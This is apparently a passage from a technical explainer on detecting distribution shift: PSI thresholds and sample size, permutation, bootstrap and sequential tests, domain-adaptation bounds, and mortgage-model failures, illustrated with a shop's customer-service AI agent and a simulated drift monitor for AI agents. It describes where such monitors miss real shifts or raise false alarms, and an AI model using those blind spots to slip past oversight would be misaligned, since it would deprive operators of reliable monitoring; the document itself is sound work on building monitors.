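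| Items in each sample | Average PSI | 95% cut-off | Chance of exceeding 0.10 | Chance of exceeding 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 83% | 19% |
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 35% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 | Practically none | Practically none |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0034 | Practically none | Practically none |

The table assumes ten categories and no shift. Simulations agree well with the formula for large samples. Du Pisanie and Visagie (2020), in *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards*, drew a million samples with no shift at each of several sizes and compared them with a fixed reference. At 10,000 items, the 95% cut-off was 0.0017, half the value in the table, because a fixed reference adds no noise. The cut-off also rises with the number of categories. At 100,000 items, it was about three times as high for 20 categories as for five.

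The formula is less accurate for small samples. With 50 items, ten equal categories and a fixed reference, it gives a 19% chance that the score exceeds 0.25, the same as for two samples of 100. Potgieter and colleagues found 23.6% in their simulation.

The customer-service agent has four types of action, with 1,000 actions in the current window and 10,000 in the reference sample. At those sizes, an unchanged month would average a PSI of 0.0033 and exceed 0.0086 one time in twenty. The measured 0.132 is far above both. In a window of only 20 actions, however, the formula gives an average of 0.15 with no shift, so 0.132 would be unremarkable. That average is only a rough guide, because more than a third of unchanged 20-action windows would contain no deletions, and their PSI would then depend on the smoothing rule.

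Ten times as much data divides the noise in the PSI by ten, but the noise in total variation by only about three. This is because the PSI roughly adds up squared differences when the differences are small, while total variation adds up their absolute values.

### Where 0.10 and 0.25 come from

Lenders commonly read a PSI below 0.10 as stable, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 as a reason to investigate, and anything higher as a reason to consider rebuilding the model. Potgieter and colleagues trace these cut-offs to a 1994 book on credit scoring by E. M. Lewis, the earliest reference to the PSI that they could find. Lewis gave the numbers in an example, without formulating a statistical hypothesis. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, notes that people use the cut-offs without reference to the rates of false alarms or missed shifts.

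The meaning of a fixed threshold therefore depends on the sample size. Du Pisanie and Visagie consider ten equal groups of borrowers and move five percentage points of the total from one group to another. The PSI is 0.055, which the convention counts as stable at any sample size. Against a fixed reference, samples of 100 borrowers from an unchanged population would average a higher score, 0.09. With 10,000 borrowers, 0.055 is over thirty times the cut-off that 95% of samples from an unchanged population would fall below. In their simulations with 1,000 to a million borrowers, no sample from an unchanged population reached 0.10.

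Potgieter and colleagues also simulated a real shift with a true PSI of 0.10. With ten categories, the measured PSI reached 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 but only 0.03% of samples of 500. An accurate estimate of this shift should stay below 0.25, so the second figure is not a failure to detect the shift, although they present it as one. The two figures show that small samples exaggerate the PSI enough to make a moderate shift look like a reason to rebuild the model.

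Neither number is tied to AI agents. An operator could still use 0.10 as a rough label for the size of a shift once the sample is large enough to make noise negligible, but would have to learn from the agent's own history whether shifts of that size matter.

### Statistical significance and the size of a shift

A score is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce it. With enough data, even very small shifts can produce significant scores. For example, moving one percentage point of the agent's actions from look-ups to deletions gives a PSI of 0.0020. Two samples of 10,000 actions would show a significant difference about three times in four, and two samples of 100,000 would almost always show one.

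One remedy is to test whether the change exceeds a stated tolerance, instead of whether there is any change at all. Du Pisanie and Visagie propose restating the hypothesis in this way, and Potgieter and colleagues work out a version for the chi-squared divergence. The operator chooses a tolerance δ, the largest acceptable change in any category's share. The test then uses the largest divergence that changes within the tolerance could produce. For an even number of categories this is

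largest tolerable χ² = δ² Σ 1/p

For the shop's agent, a tolerance of two percentage points corresponds to a score of 0.0004 × 32, or 0.0128. The cut-off is higher to allow for sampling error. At the 5% level and with a fixed reference, it is about 0.030 for 1,000 actions and 0.017 for 10,000, and it approaches 0.0128 as the number of actions grows. The cut-off for an ordinary test of no change is 0.0078 for 1,000 actions and falls towards zero with more data. The agent's score of 0.22 exceeds all of these cut-offs. A one-point move scores 0.0022, which is within the tolerance however much data the shop collects.

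In a simple risk model, if each action's failure rate stays the same, a tolerance of δ also limits the change in the overall failure rate to δ times the sum of the actions' failure rates. If the four rates add up to 0.05, a tolerance of two percentage points limits the change to one failure per thousand actions.

The method has two weaknesses. First, it can miss changes in common categories. A four-point move from look-ups to answers exceeds the tolerance but gives a divergence of only 0.0085. A shop that wants a firm limit on every share should check each one separately, with a margin for sampling error. Second, the tolerance that Potgieter and colleagues recommend shrinks as the sample grows, because it is a multiple of the smallest standard error among the categories. For 10,000 borrowers in 20 equal groups, it is 0.15 percentage points, or about 15 borrowers in a group of 500. In one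 such portfolio, a PSI of 0.0045 was enough for a "rebuild" verdict. This brings back much of the large-sample problem that the tolerance was meant to solve. An operator can avoid it by choosing the tolerance, δ, based on the consequences of a change and keeping it fixed.

### Thresholds from shuffling and resampling

The chi-squared formula covers the PSI and its relatives when every category has a reasonable number of cases. For other scores, such as MMD on embeddings, an operator can obtain a threshold from the data by a permutation test:

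1. Combine the reference sample and the current window.
2. Shuffle the items and split them into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the score between the two groups.
4. Repeat this 999 times.
5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by 1,000.

The result is the p-value, the chance of a score at least this high if nothing has changed. Without a shift, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, so the real score should look like one of the shuffled ones. A p-value below 0.05 counts as significant at the 5% level. If the operator chooses bins or a kernel bandwidth from the reference sample, each shuffle must repeat that choice on its own reference group so that the real and shuffled scores are comparable.

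A bootstrap is more convenient when the operator wants a threshold before the new data arrive. It draws pairs of samples from the reference data with replacement, so that an item can appear more than once, and computes the score for each pair. The 95th percentile of these scores becomes the threshold. The two samples in each pair must be the same sizes as the two samples the operator will later compare.

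A July 2026 simulation in *Recursive Governance* shows how much sample sizes matter. It covers 17 imaginary agents at a financial institution, divided into three tiers by risk. The score is one minus the cosine similarity between the average embedding of an agent's written reasoning in recent runs and the average from its validation runs. For the highest tier, the validation average uses 500 runs and the recent average uses 100.

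A common shortcut splits the 500 reference runs in half and uses the distance between the halves as the baseline. The noise in this comparison is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250, or 0.008, while in the real comparison it is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100, or 0.012, so the baseline is a third too low. According to the paper, the shortcut flags an unchanged high-tier agent about 90% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The rate is so high because the score adds up many small errors across the 128 coordinates of each embedding, which keeps its chance values close to their average. If the errors are about equally large and independent, the chance values typically vary by only about an eighth, so nearly all of them exceed a threshold based on an average that is a third too low.

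The paper's remedy is a matched bootstrap, which repeatedly draws one sample of 500 and one of 100 from the validation runs. The three unchanged high-tier agents scored more than 1.2 times the old threshold but only 0.70 to 0.83 times the new one. For the lowest tier, the shortcut had instead set the threshold too high, because it compared halves of only 25 reference runs each. One agent that had drifted received only a mild warning until the matched bootstrap lowered its threshold from 0.126 to about 0.052.

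With matched thresholds, the monitor cleared all ten unchanged agents and flagged all seven drifted ones. This perfect result was partly luck, because at the false-alarm rates set for the three tiers, a correctly calibrated monitor would flag at least one of the ten unchanged agents in almost half of such simulations. The design also helped, because the added drift was large, with scores 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold, and the embeddings were synthetic. The simulation is good evidence about the sample-size error, which follows from the arithmetic, but weak evidence that the monitor would detect subtle drift in real agents.

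### How often tests detect real shifts

A test's power depends on the size of the shift as well as the amount of data. Under the chi-squared approximation, the shop needs about 50 actions to have an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point move from look-ups to deletions against a fixed reference. It needs about 5,000 to detect a one-point move, because a shift one-tenth the size requires a hundred times the data.

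For more complex data, the historical benchmark is the 2019 version of the study by Rabanser and colleagues. They used two image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs, and altered the test images in ten ways, including noise, rotation, adversarial changes designed to mislead a classifier, and the removal of images from one class. Each alteration affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. The researchers combined several ways of summarising an image with several two-sample tests at the 5% level, and repeated each experiment on five random splits of the data.

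The best method overall ran a KS test on each of the class probabilities from an existing image classifier. It divided the 5% significance level by the number of tests, a safeguard called the Bonferroni correction. The table shows the share of shifts this method detected, averaged over all the alterations.

| New images | Shifts detected |
|---|---|
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 70% |
| 10,000 | 79% |

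Even with 10,000 images, the best detector missed about a fifth of the shifts. Detection rates also varied widely with the size of the shift and the share of images affected. The method detected large shifts 54% of the time with 20 images, the same rate as for small shifts with 10,000. It found the weakest noise in only 10% of trials, even with 10,000 images. With 1,000 images, the detection rate was 54% when an alteration affected a tenth of the images and 84% when it affected all of them.

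These rates depend on the mix of alterations the researchers chose, so they don't predict how often a monitor would detect shifts in an agent's requests. Still, they show that a non-significant result from 100 items is weak evidence of stability. The classifier two-sample test did worse than the best method at every sample size, detecting 21% of shifts with 100 images and 67% with 10,000.

### The 2026 reproduction and its failures

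In October 2026, *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* reported a reproduction of three of the detectors: KS tests on individual pixels, KS tests on random combinations of pixels, and MMD. The average absolute difference from the published detection rates ranged from 0.030 to 0.053 across the three, and the largest single difference was 0.14. This supports the original measurements for these detectors. The reproduction did not include the best detector, so that detector's rates still rest on the original study.

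The reproduced detectors did worst on adversarial changes, which barely alter the pixel values but are meant to change the classifier's answer. With 1,000 altered photographs, both KS methods detected none of these shifts and MMD detected 7%. Removing images from one class was also hard to detect. The KS methods detected at most 27% of these shifts among the digits and 13% among the photographs.

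The researchers then ran detectors on a table of 137.5 million rows from the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They added an artificial yes/no label to each row and changed the rule behind it partway through the table, so that the shift had a known starting point. They compared 50 successive blocks of rows with a fixed reference sample.

KS tests on separate columns raised an alarm for every block, including those before the change. Two columns held identifiers, one with about 5.9 million distinct values. The KS statistic for these columns was about 0.20 whether or not the label had shifted, while the real change in the label gave about 0.06. The researchers had taken the first rows of each block instead of a random sample, and they could not tell whether this or the nature of the identifiers caused the problem. Order numbers or sampling the two periods differently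 could cause the same failure in the shop's scores. An exact MMD test also failed, with false alarms in 98% of the unchanged blocks, even though the same program had reproduced the published image results.

A faster approximation of MMD worked much better when the shift was strong. When the shift flipped 5–10% of all labels in the table, it detected an average of 80% of the affected blocks and falsely flagged 3% of the others. When the shift flipped only 0.29–0.57% of labels, it detected none. The researchers set its threshold from 29 unchanged blocks, and one unusual block largely determined the value. The true false-alarm rate is uncertain with so few blocks, and some of them also counted towards the reported 3%.

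### Repeated checks

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. If the shop tests its agent every day for 30 days and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.785

or about 79%. Daily tests on eight channels, such as requests, tool choices and refusals, would produce an average of 12 false alarms a month.

The Bonferroni correction keeps the monthly chance of a false alarm at or below 5% by testing each day at 0.05/30, or about 0.17%. With four actions and a fixed reference, this roughly doubles the PSI cut-off, from 7.8/n to 15.2/n. The correction is valid even if the daily tests are dependent because their windows overlap or they share a reference sample. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* points out that such dependence makes the nominal 5% hard to interpret. For example, an unusual reference sample can raise every score and cause a long run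 of false alarms.

The Bonferroni correction requires the operator to decide in advance how many tests to run, which is awkward for an agent that runs indefinitely. With a sequential test, the operator can check after every action. For the shop, the operator could pick a shift worth detecting, such as the change from P to Q in the original table, and start a running total at 1. After each action, the operator multiplies the total by that action's density ratio, q/p. A deletion triples the total, a look-up multiplies it by 0.8, and an answer or refund leaves it unchanged.

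If the actions still follow P and are independent, the average multiplier is 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the total ever reaches 20 and sets off a false alarm is then at most one in twenty, however long the operator watches. If the actions follow Q instead, the logarithm of the total grows by an average of KL(Q‖P), or 0.0755, per action, so it takes about 40 actions to reach ln 20, or about 3.0.

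Detection is this fast only when the shift begins near the start of monitoring and resembles the chosen Q. The total can shrink during a shift that doesn't resemble Q, so operators often average the totals for several possible shifts. The total also shrinks while nothing changes. After 1,000 ordinary actions its logarithm would be about −57, so a shift that began then would take nearly 800 more actions to set off the alarm.

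Resetting the total to 1 whenever it falls below 1 removes this delay. The result is a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a standard tool in industrial quality control. With resets, an alarm level of 20 guarantees only that the average wait for a false alarm is at least 20 actions. Raising the level to 10,000 raises this minimum to 10,000 actions, and detecting the change to Q then takes roughly 120 actions. For a permanent monitor, the average time between false alarms is usually a more useful target than a 5% chance of any false alarm over its lifetime.

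### Correlated actions

The thresholds so far treat each action as separate evidence, but actions in the same run are usually related. For example, an agent cleaning up duplicate accounts may delete ten records in one run, while most runs delete none.

Suppose the shop records 100 runs of 20 actions, and the correlation between actions in the same run is 0.2. The standard correction, called the design effect, is

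1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2 = 4.8

The 2,000 actions then give only as much information as about 417 independent ones (2,000/4.8). If the correlation is the same for every type of action, noise in the PSI is 4.8 times what the ordinary formula predicts. With four types of action and a fixed reference, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time would give them about 65% of the time.

Collecting more runs helps much more than making each run longer, which adds little information. If the correlation between actions in the same run is 0.2, a run of any length gives at most as much information as five independent actions, so 100 runs give at most as much as 500.

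The shop can correct for this by shuffling or resampling whole runs instead of single actions, which keeps related actions together and requires no estimate of the correlation. If runs from the same customer or the same day are also related, it should keep those runs together. In the sequential test, each multiplier should instead use the probability of an action given everything earlier in the run.

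Rabanser and colleagues left shift detection in data that arrive over time as an open problem because neighbouring items are strongly correlated. *Recursive Governance* acknowledges that its matched bootstrap may set thresholds too low for such data and suggests resampling blocks of consecutive runs. The shop can check its own threshold by applying it to past months with no known change. If a test designed for 5% false alarms flags a third of those months, the threshold is too low for routine use, possibly because of related runs or ordinary seasonal variation.

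## Why statistical risk models fail when the distribution changes

A score above its threshold is evidence that the current distribution differs from the reference distribution. The shop's estimate of its failure rate may still be accurate, depending on what the risk model uses and what has changed.

### From a lapsed guarantee to an error

The general argument against relying on an old risk model has three premises:

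1. People fit a risk model to past cases so that its average loss over P is small.
2. Statistical theory guarantees a similar average loss on new cases if they also come from P.
3. After deployment, the cases come from Q.

If Q differs from P, the guarantee no longer applies. Ben-David (2012) notes in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* that most guarantees in statistical learning assume the environment stays the same throughout.

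Suppose the shop's history contains 10,000 independent cases and 100 failures. The estimated failure rate is 1.00%, with a 95% interval of about 0.8% to 1.2%. A million cases with the same rate would narrow the interval to between 0.98% and 1.02%. Both intervals estimate the failure rate under P, so the extra data would give the shop no information about the rate under a different Q.

A risk model may still be accurate when its guarantee no longer holds. The failure rates of the agent's four actions show the difference between losing the guarantee and making an error.

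| Action | Failure rate | Historical share (P) | This month's share (Q) | Failures per 100 cases, P | Failures per 100 cases, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Answer | 0.5% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Refund | 2% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Delete a record | 10% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| All actions | | | | 1.00 | 1.99 |

A model that uses only the historical average predicts a failure rate of 1.00% this month, about half the true rate. A model that stores a failure rate for each action and weights those rates by each action's current share correctly predicts 1.99%, even though the guarantee no longer holds for either model.

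The result changes after the database merger, which makes some previously harmless deletions harmful. Suppose deletions now fail 30% of the time.

| Situation | True failure rate | Average-only model | Action-type model | Total variation of the action mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% | 0 |
| More deletions | 1.99% | 1.00% | 1.99% | 0.10 |
| Deletions fail more often | 2.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% | 0 |
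| Both changes | 4.99% | 1.00% | 1.99% | 0.10 |

In the third row both models are wrong by half, and every score computed from the action mix is zero.

### How far a shift can move the failure rate

If each action keeps its failure rate r, the overall rate changes by Σ (q − p) r. The increases in share add up to the total variation, and so do the decreases. The sum is therefore largest when all the growth is in the riskiest action and all the decline is in the safest, which gives the bound

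|change in failure rate| ≤ TV(P, Q) × (highest r − lowest r)

For the shop this is 0.10 × (0.10 − 0.001), or 0.0099. The actual change is also 0.0099, because every case that moved went from look-ups, the safest action, to deletions, the riskiest. Most shifts of the same size would produce a smaller change.

The bound also applies to financial costs. If the average cost of an action's failures ranges from 0 to 50 dollars per case, a total variation of 0.10 can change the expected cost by at most 5 dollars per case. If nobody can set an upper limit on an action's cost, the bound is useless.

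A bound through the KL divergence follows from Pinsker's inequality, which holds in both directions:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL/2)

KL(Q‖P) is 0.0755, so total variation is at most 0.194 and the failure rate can change by at most 0.0192, almost twice the true change. KL(P‖Q), at 0.0566, gives a slightly lower limit of 0.0167. Neither limit helps an operator who has already computed total variation.

The KL divergence is more useful when the calculation starts from the loss. In *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) look for the smallest KL(Q‖P) at which the average loss reaches a limit the operator won't accept. They argue that people find it easier to name an intolerable loss than a plausible amount of shift. The solution is to multiply each action's share by e^(θr), where r is the action's loss, and rescale the shares to add up to 1, with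 θ chosen so that the new average loss equals the limit.

If the shop's limit is a failure rate of 2%, θ is about 12.8. The smallest shift that reaches the limit raises deletions to about 15% of actions and has a KL divergence of 0.074. Any shift with a smaller divergence keeps the failure rate below 2%, provided each type of action fails as often as before. This month's divergence of 0.0755 is slightly higher, although the failure rate is still 1.99%. Pinsker's inequality gives a looser upper bound of 2.92% on the failure rate.

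Namkoong and colleagues prove that their measure can be much harder to estimate from data when the loss limit is high, because it then depends on the rarest cases, those with the largest losses. The measure also excludes shifts that introduce losses outside the historical range, since the KL divergence is infinite for those shifts.

All these bounds assume that each action's failure rate stays the same. When the rates change too, the total change splits exactly into two parts:

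Σ q r_Q − Σ p r_P = Σ (q − p) r_P + Σ q (r_Q − r_P)

Here r_P and r_Q are an action's old and new failure rates. The first sum on the right side of the equation is the effect of the change in mix, and the second is the effect of the change in failure rates. When deletions triple and their failure rate rises to 30%, the mix effect adds 0.99 percentage points and the rate effect adds 3.00. Under the old mix, the same change in rates would have added only 1.00 point, so the two changes together add more than the sum of what each would add alone. The shop can compute the mix effect from action counts and old failure rates, but it needs current outcomes to compute the rate effect.

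### The term that needs outcomes

Learning theory leads to a similar split for models that classify cases. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier h from a set H of possible classifiers. Each one labels a case as harmful or harmless, and its error is the share of cases it labels wrongly. Apart from an allowance for sampling error, their bound is

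error_Q(h) ≤ error_P(h) + ½d(P, Q) + λ

The term ½d is the largest difference between P and Q in how often any two classifiers in H disagree. It includes only changes that could affect the classifiers' errors, so it never exceeds total variation. Operators can estimate it without outcome data by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, much as in the classifier two-sample test.

The last term, λ, is the smallest combined error, on P plus on Q, that any single classifier in H can achieve. If h* is that best classifier, the bound follows in three steps:

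1. On Q, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree.
2. That disagreement rate is at most ½d higher under Q than under P.
3. Under P, the disagreement rate is at most the error of h plus the error of h*.

For the shop, let H contain the 16 ways of labelling each of the four actions harmful or harmless. No action fails more than half the time, so the best classifier labels all of them harmless, and its error equals the failure rate. After the rise in deletions, ½d is 0.10 and λ is 1.00% + 1.99%, or 2.99%. The bound is 13.99%, compared with a true error of 1.99%. With 10,000 actions in each sample and 95% confidence, the allowance for sampling error adds about 36 percentage points, raising the bound to roughly 50%. The bound is useless as a forecast, but it does show which parts of the problem can be measured with unlabelled data.

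They cannot measure λ because it includes errors on Q, and measuring those errors requires current outcomes. A small λ means that one classifier in the set works well in both periods. The database merger raises λ from 2.00% to 3.00% while ½d stays at zero. Ben-David and colleagues explain that if λ is large, no classifier in the set does well in both periods, and training on old data alone cannot be expected to find a good one for the new period.

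The difficulty remains even under a stronger assumption about the shift. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines three assumptions: the old and new inputs are similar, some classifier has a low error on both, and the shift is a pure covariate shift. It proves that if either of the first two is missing, the remaining assumptions cannot guarantee success for any learning method that has no outcome data from the new distribution. Reweighting old cases to resemble new ones can help greatly in one task and do serious damage in another, even when the two tasks look identical in the available data.

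Covariate shift is a weak assumption because it keeps the outcome probabilities fixed for every input but doesn't determine them for inputs that nobody has observed. If almost every customer request is a new text, two possible sets of outcome probabilities can match on every past request and still differ on most future ones.

### Mechanisms of failure

Changes in the mix and in the failure rates account for an error numerically, but an operator who wants to prevent or repair it also needs to know its cause. Some causes involve how people built or used the model.

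A model may have no past data on a case. In the discount-code example, where the new action makes up 2% of traffic, the four old actions contribute 0.99 points to the failure rate. The new action could contribute from 0 to 2 points, so the overall rate lies between 0.99% and 2.99%. Any estimate within that range depends on an assumption, such as that discount codes fail as often as refunds. A few past cases help only a little. If the agent has issued ten codes without a failure, their true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

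A model may also rely on an incidental correlation that holds in the historical data but can disappear later. Suppose refunds fail 1% of the time for long-standing customers and 3% for new customers. Long-standing customers request refunds through a form in the shop's app, while new customers, who make half the requests, can only request them by email. A model given the channel but not the customer's history learns to predict 1% for the form and 3% for email. If the shop then opens the form to everyone and closes the email address, the model predicts 1% for all refunds, although 2% still fail. A model that used the customer's history would remain correct.

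*GRIT* (Bai, Currie et al., 2025) analyses this problem for models that add up weighted features. It shows that the loss on new data is at most the loss on the old data, plus the effect of changes in stable features, whose link to the outcome holds, plus the effect of changes in unstable features, whose link may not. The last effect is at most the size of the shift in the unstable features times the weight the model gives them, so it is zero for a model that ignores them. But ignoring them can reduce accuracy on the old data. Without the channel, the shop's model would predict 2% for every refund and could no longer separate the 1% group from the 3% group.

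Testing on held-out historical data may not reveal such a weakness. Namkoong and colleagues trained two standard models on 2015 data to predict whether people use healthcare resources. The models were almost equally accurate on other data from that year, but their accuracy diverged sharply in later years. This shows that models with nearly equal accuracy under P can perform very differently under Q, though the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

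People can also change the outcomes by reacting to the model. If the shop lets deletions with a low predicted risk skip human review, and reviewers had been catching mistakes among them, more of those deletions will fail. Extra review of high-risk deletions means fewer of them fail, so the model's predictions look too high. If the shop then refits the model without recording which deletions got extra review, the new version will rate those deletions as safe, and the shop may withdraw the reviewers who made them safe. A relationship estimated under one policy can change when people adapt to another, a problem economists call the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas.

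### Calibration and ranking

A risk model can lose either calibration or ranking accuracy and keep the other. It is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that about 10% of cases with a predicted risk of 10% fail. It ranks well if it tends to give failures higher predicted risks than successes. Ranking is commonly measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen success, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

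The action-type model has a historical AUC of 0.86. After the database merger, the AUC rises to 0.93, because deletions were already at the top of the ranking and now account for three-quarters of all failures. But the model predicts a 10% risk for deletions, which fail 30% of the time, and its overall forecast is half the true failure rate. An operator who monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

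A model's total forecast can also stay correct while its ranking of actions becomes wrong. If deletions stopped failing and look-ups failed 1.1% of the time, the overall failure rate would still be 1.00%, but the model would rank deletions, now the safest action, as the most dangerous.

How the shop uses the model determines whether poor ranking or poor calibration matters more. The shop needs only a good ranking to choose the 50 riskiest cases a day for human review, but it needs calibrated probabilities to set aside money for compensation or to stop the agent when expected losses exceed a limit. Recalibrating can correct probabilities that are consistently too high or too low as soon as the shop has enough recent outcomes, whereas fixing a poor ranking usually requires new features or a new model.

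### Subprime mortgages before the financial crisis

A well-documented failure of this kind occurred in home lending. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) studies securitized subprime mortgages, which American lenders issued to borrowers with weak credit between 1997 and 2006 and then sold to investors.

In their explanation, a lender who sells a loan has much less reason than one who keeps it to find out whether the borrower's job is secure or whether an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. This is because investors cannot verify such "soft" information and pay only for what is on record, such as the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. As more lenders sold their loans, they screened borrowers less, so new borrowers were riskier than earlier ones who looked the same on paper.

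Interest rates on new loans are consistent with this account. In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in these rates. By 2006 they explained almost 50%, which suggests that lenders had largely stopped using other information.

The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes/no outcomes, to loans from 1997 to 2000, when securitization was less common. The model used the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, type of loan, prepayment penalty and level of documentation to predict whether a borrower would default within two years. They then applied it, unchanged, to later loans.

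The model predicted too few defaults in every year from 2001 to 2006. Among loans from 2004, 13.9% defaulted, and the average prediction was 7.8 percentage points too low, so it predicted fewer than half of the defaults that occurred. The gap grew to 14.7 points for loans from 2005 and 25.5 points for loans from 2006. The 2006 figure may be too small, because the data ended in May 2008, before some of those loans were two years old.

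Refitting the model each year on all earlier loans reduced the gap to 8.3 points for 2005 and 15.1 points for 2006. The data for each refit included some loans made under the new conditions, but most of it came from before the market changed further.

Falling house prices probably contributed to the model's underprediction of defaults on loans from 2005 and 2006, as Rajan and colleagues acknowledge. But the model also underpredicted defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, when prices were rising. About half of the error remained when the researchers refitted the model each year and also added the change in state house prices over the two years after each loan.

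Other comparisons support their account more directly. Errors were larger for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios, for whom soft information matters most. From 2003 onwards, they were also larger for low-documentation loans than for fully documented ones. As a control, the researchers predicted defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000 using only earlier loans, and the average error was close to zero. None of these comparisons measures the missing soft information itself, so the mechanism remains an inference, but house prices alone would not easily explain the whole pattern.

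The model also seems to have become worse at ranking loans by risk. Its pseudo-R², a rough measure of how well a model explains yes/no outcomes, was 7% in the original period. When the researchers regressed later defaults on the model's predictions, the pseudo-R² was about 3% for loans from 2001 and 1% for loans from 2006. That regression can correct for predictions that are too high or too low overall, so such an error probably doesn't explain the low figures.

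As with the database merger, a shift score on the borrowers' recorded features would not have measured the decline in screening.

### Mortgages across a full credit cycle

*Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) tested whether the problem was specific to that market. It used millions of American mortgages from 2004 to 2016, including loans to borrowers with good credit and loans that lenders had kept. Kiefer and Mayock fitted a model to each year's loans and used it to predict how many loans from every other year would become at least 90 days overdue, or otherwise default, within two years.

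Models could make large errors on loans from just one year earlier or later. Those fitted to loans from 2006 predicted 37% too few defaults in 2007 for home purchases and 52% too few for refinancing. Those fitted to loans from 2007 predicted 47% and 113% too many in 2006, respectively. Predictions were much better when conditions were similar. A purchase model fitted to loans from 2012 had errors between −20% and +5% for the years from 2013 to 2016.

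Separating changes in the mix of borrowers from changes in default rates helps explain the 2007 result. Among purchase loans, 8.6% of those from 2006 and 11.8% of those from 2007 defaulted. The model underpredicted the 2007 rate by 37%, which means it predicted about 7.4%, less than the 2006 rate. The 2007 borrowers therefore looked slightly safer than the 2006 borrowers on the characteristics the model used, and the whole increase came from higher default rates among borrowers with the same recorded characteristics.

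Accurate economic forecasts would have fixed only part of this problem. The researchers gave some models the actual changes in house prices, mortgage rates and unemployment over the two years after each loan. For 2007, those models, when fitted to 2006 data, still predicted 12% too few defaults on purchase loans and 32% too few on refinancing loans.

Random forests, a more flexible kind of model that combines the votes of many decision trees, usually did worse than logistic regression when given the same knowledge of the future. Part of their error may come from a fixed cut-off, tuned on loans from 2004, that counted a loan as a default only if at least 70% of the trees voted for it. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that logistic regression failed merely because it was too simple. Fitting to a mixture of good and bad years generally made the logistic models more stable but had little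 effect on the forests.

Kiefer and Mayock also argue that securitization does not fully explain the instability. The kind of securitization that Rajan and colleagues studied had almost disappeared by about 2008, but the models remained unstable afterwards. Kiefer and Mayock argue that the link between what lenders record and what later triggers a default, such as a fall in house prices, changes with the economy and with borrowers' expectations. The two explanations are compatible, since weaker screening could have added to a more general instability. In both, the probability of default for a given set of recorded features changed.

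### When a well-specified model survives

Covariate shift does not harm a well-specified model trained on enough data. A model is well specified if its form can match the true failure rate for every input. With enough data, such a model learns the true rates whatever the mix of inputs, so its predictions stay correct when the mix changes. For example, the action-type model's forecast of 1.99% was exact. This is a valid objection to the general argument, but both conditions are hard to meet.

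The recorded inputs must capture every difference between cases that affects failure and changes in frequency. Suppose three-quarters of past deletions removed duplicate accounts and failed 2% of the time, while the rest removed active customers and failed 34% of the time, giving the same 10% average as before. If the newspaper story leads only active customers to request erasure, all the additional deletions carry the 34% failure rate. The failure rate for deletions rises to 26% and the overall rate to 4.39%, but the action-type model still predicts an overall rate of 1.99%. This is covariate shift for an operator who records the type of account, and concept shift for one who records only the action.

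The model's form must also be right beyond the range of most past data. Suppose all past runs had either 10 or 20 steps, and the failure rate grows with the square of a run's length, from 0.5% at 10 steps to 2% at 20. A straight line fits this history perfectly. It predicts a 6.5% failure rate for a 50-step run, but the true rate is 12.5%. No test on past runs could have revealed the error, because the line and the curve agree at both lengths.

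Even with the right inputs and form, the model needs enough past data on the cases that are now common. If the shop estimated the deletion failure rate from 500 past deletions, the estimate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. This adds 0.07 points of uncertainty to the overall failure rate when deletions are 5% of actions and 0.20 points when they are 15%. A shift towards rare actions therefore magnifies errors that were too small to notice before.

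The shop can reduce this error by collecting more cases when there are only four actions, but it may never have enough cases when the inputs are detailed. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, shows that the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under strong assumptions about how the old and new data are related and when a simple rule fits the new data perfectly. Recording more about each case makes the shop less likely to miss an important difference, but leaves it with fewer past cases like each new one.

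## Whether a shift score predicts harm

An agent with a high shift score may fail more often than before, less often, or equally often. In each row of the table, ten percentage points of the shop's traffic move from one action to another, and each action keeps its past failure rate.

| Shift | Total variation | PSI | New failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From look-ups to deletions | 0.10 | 0.132 | 1.99% |
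| From look-ups to answers | 0.10 | 0.051 | 1.04% |
| From refunds to look-ups | 0.10 | 0.128 | 0.81% |

The historical failure rate was 1.00%. Total variation is the same in all three cases. The PSI is lower for the move to answers only because answers were already common. The PSI is almost the same for the shift that doubles failures and the shift that removes nearly a fifth of them. If the agent stopped deleting records and looked up orders instead, the PSI would be infinite, even though the failure rate would fall to about 0.5%.

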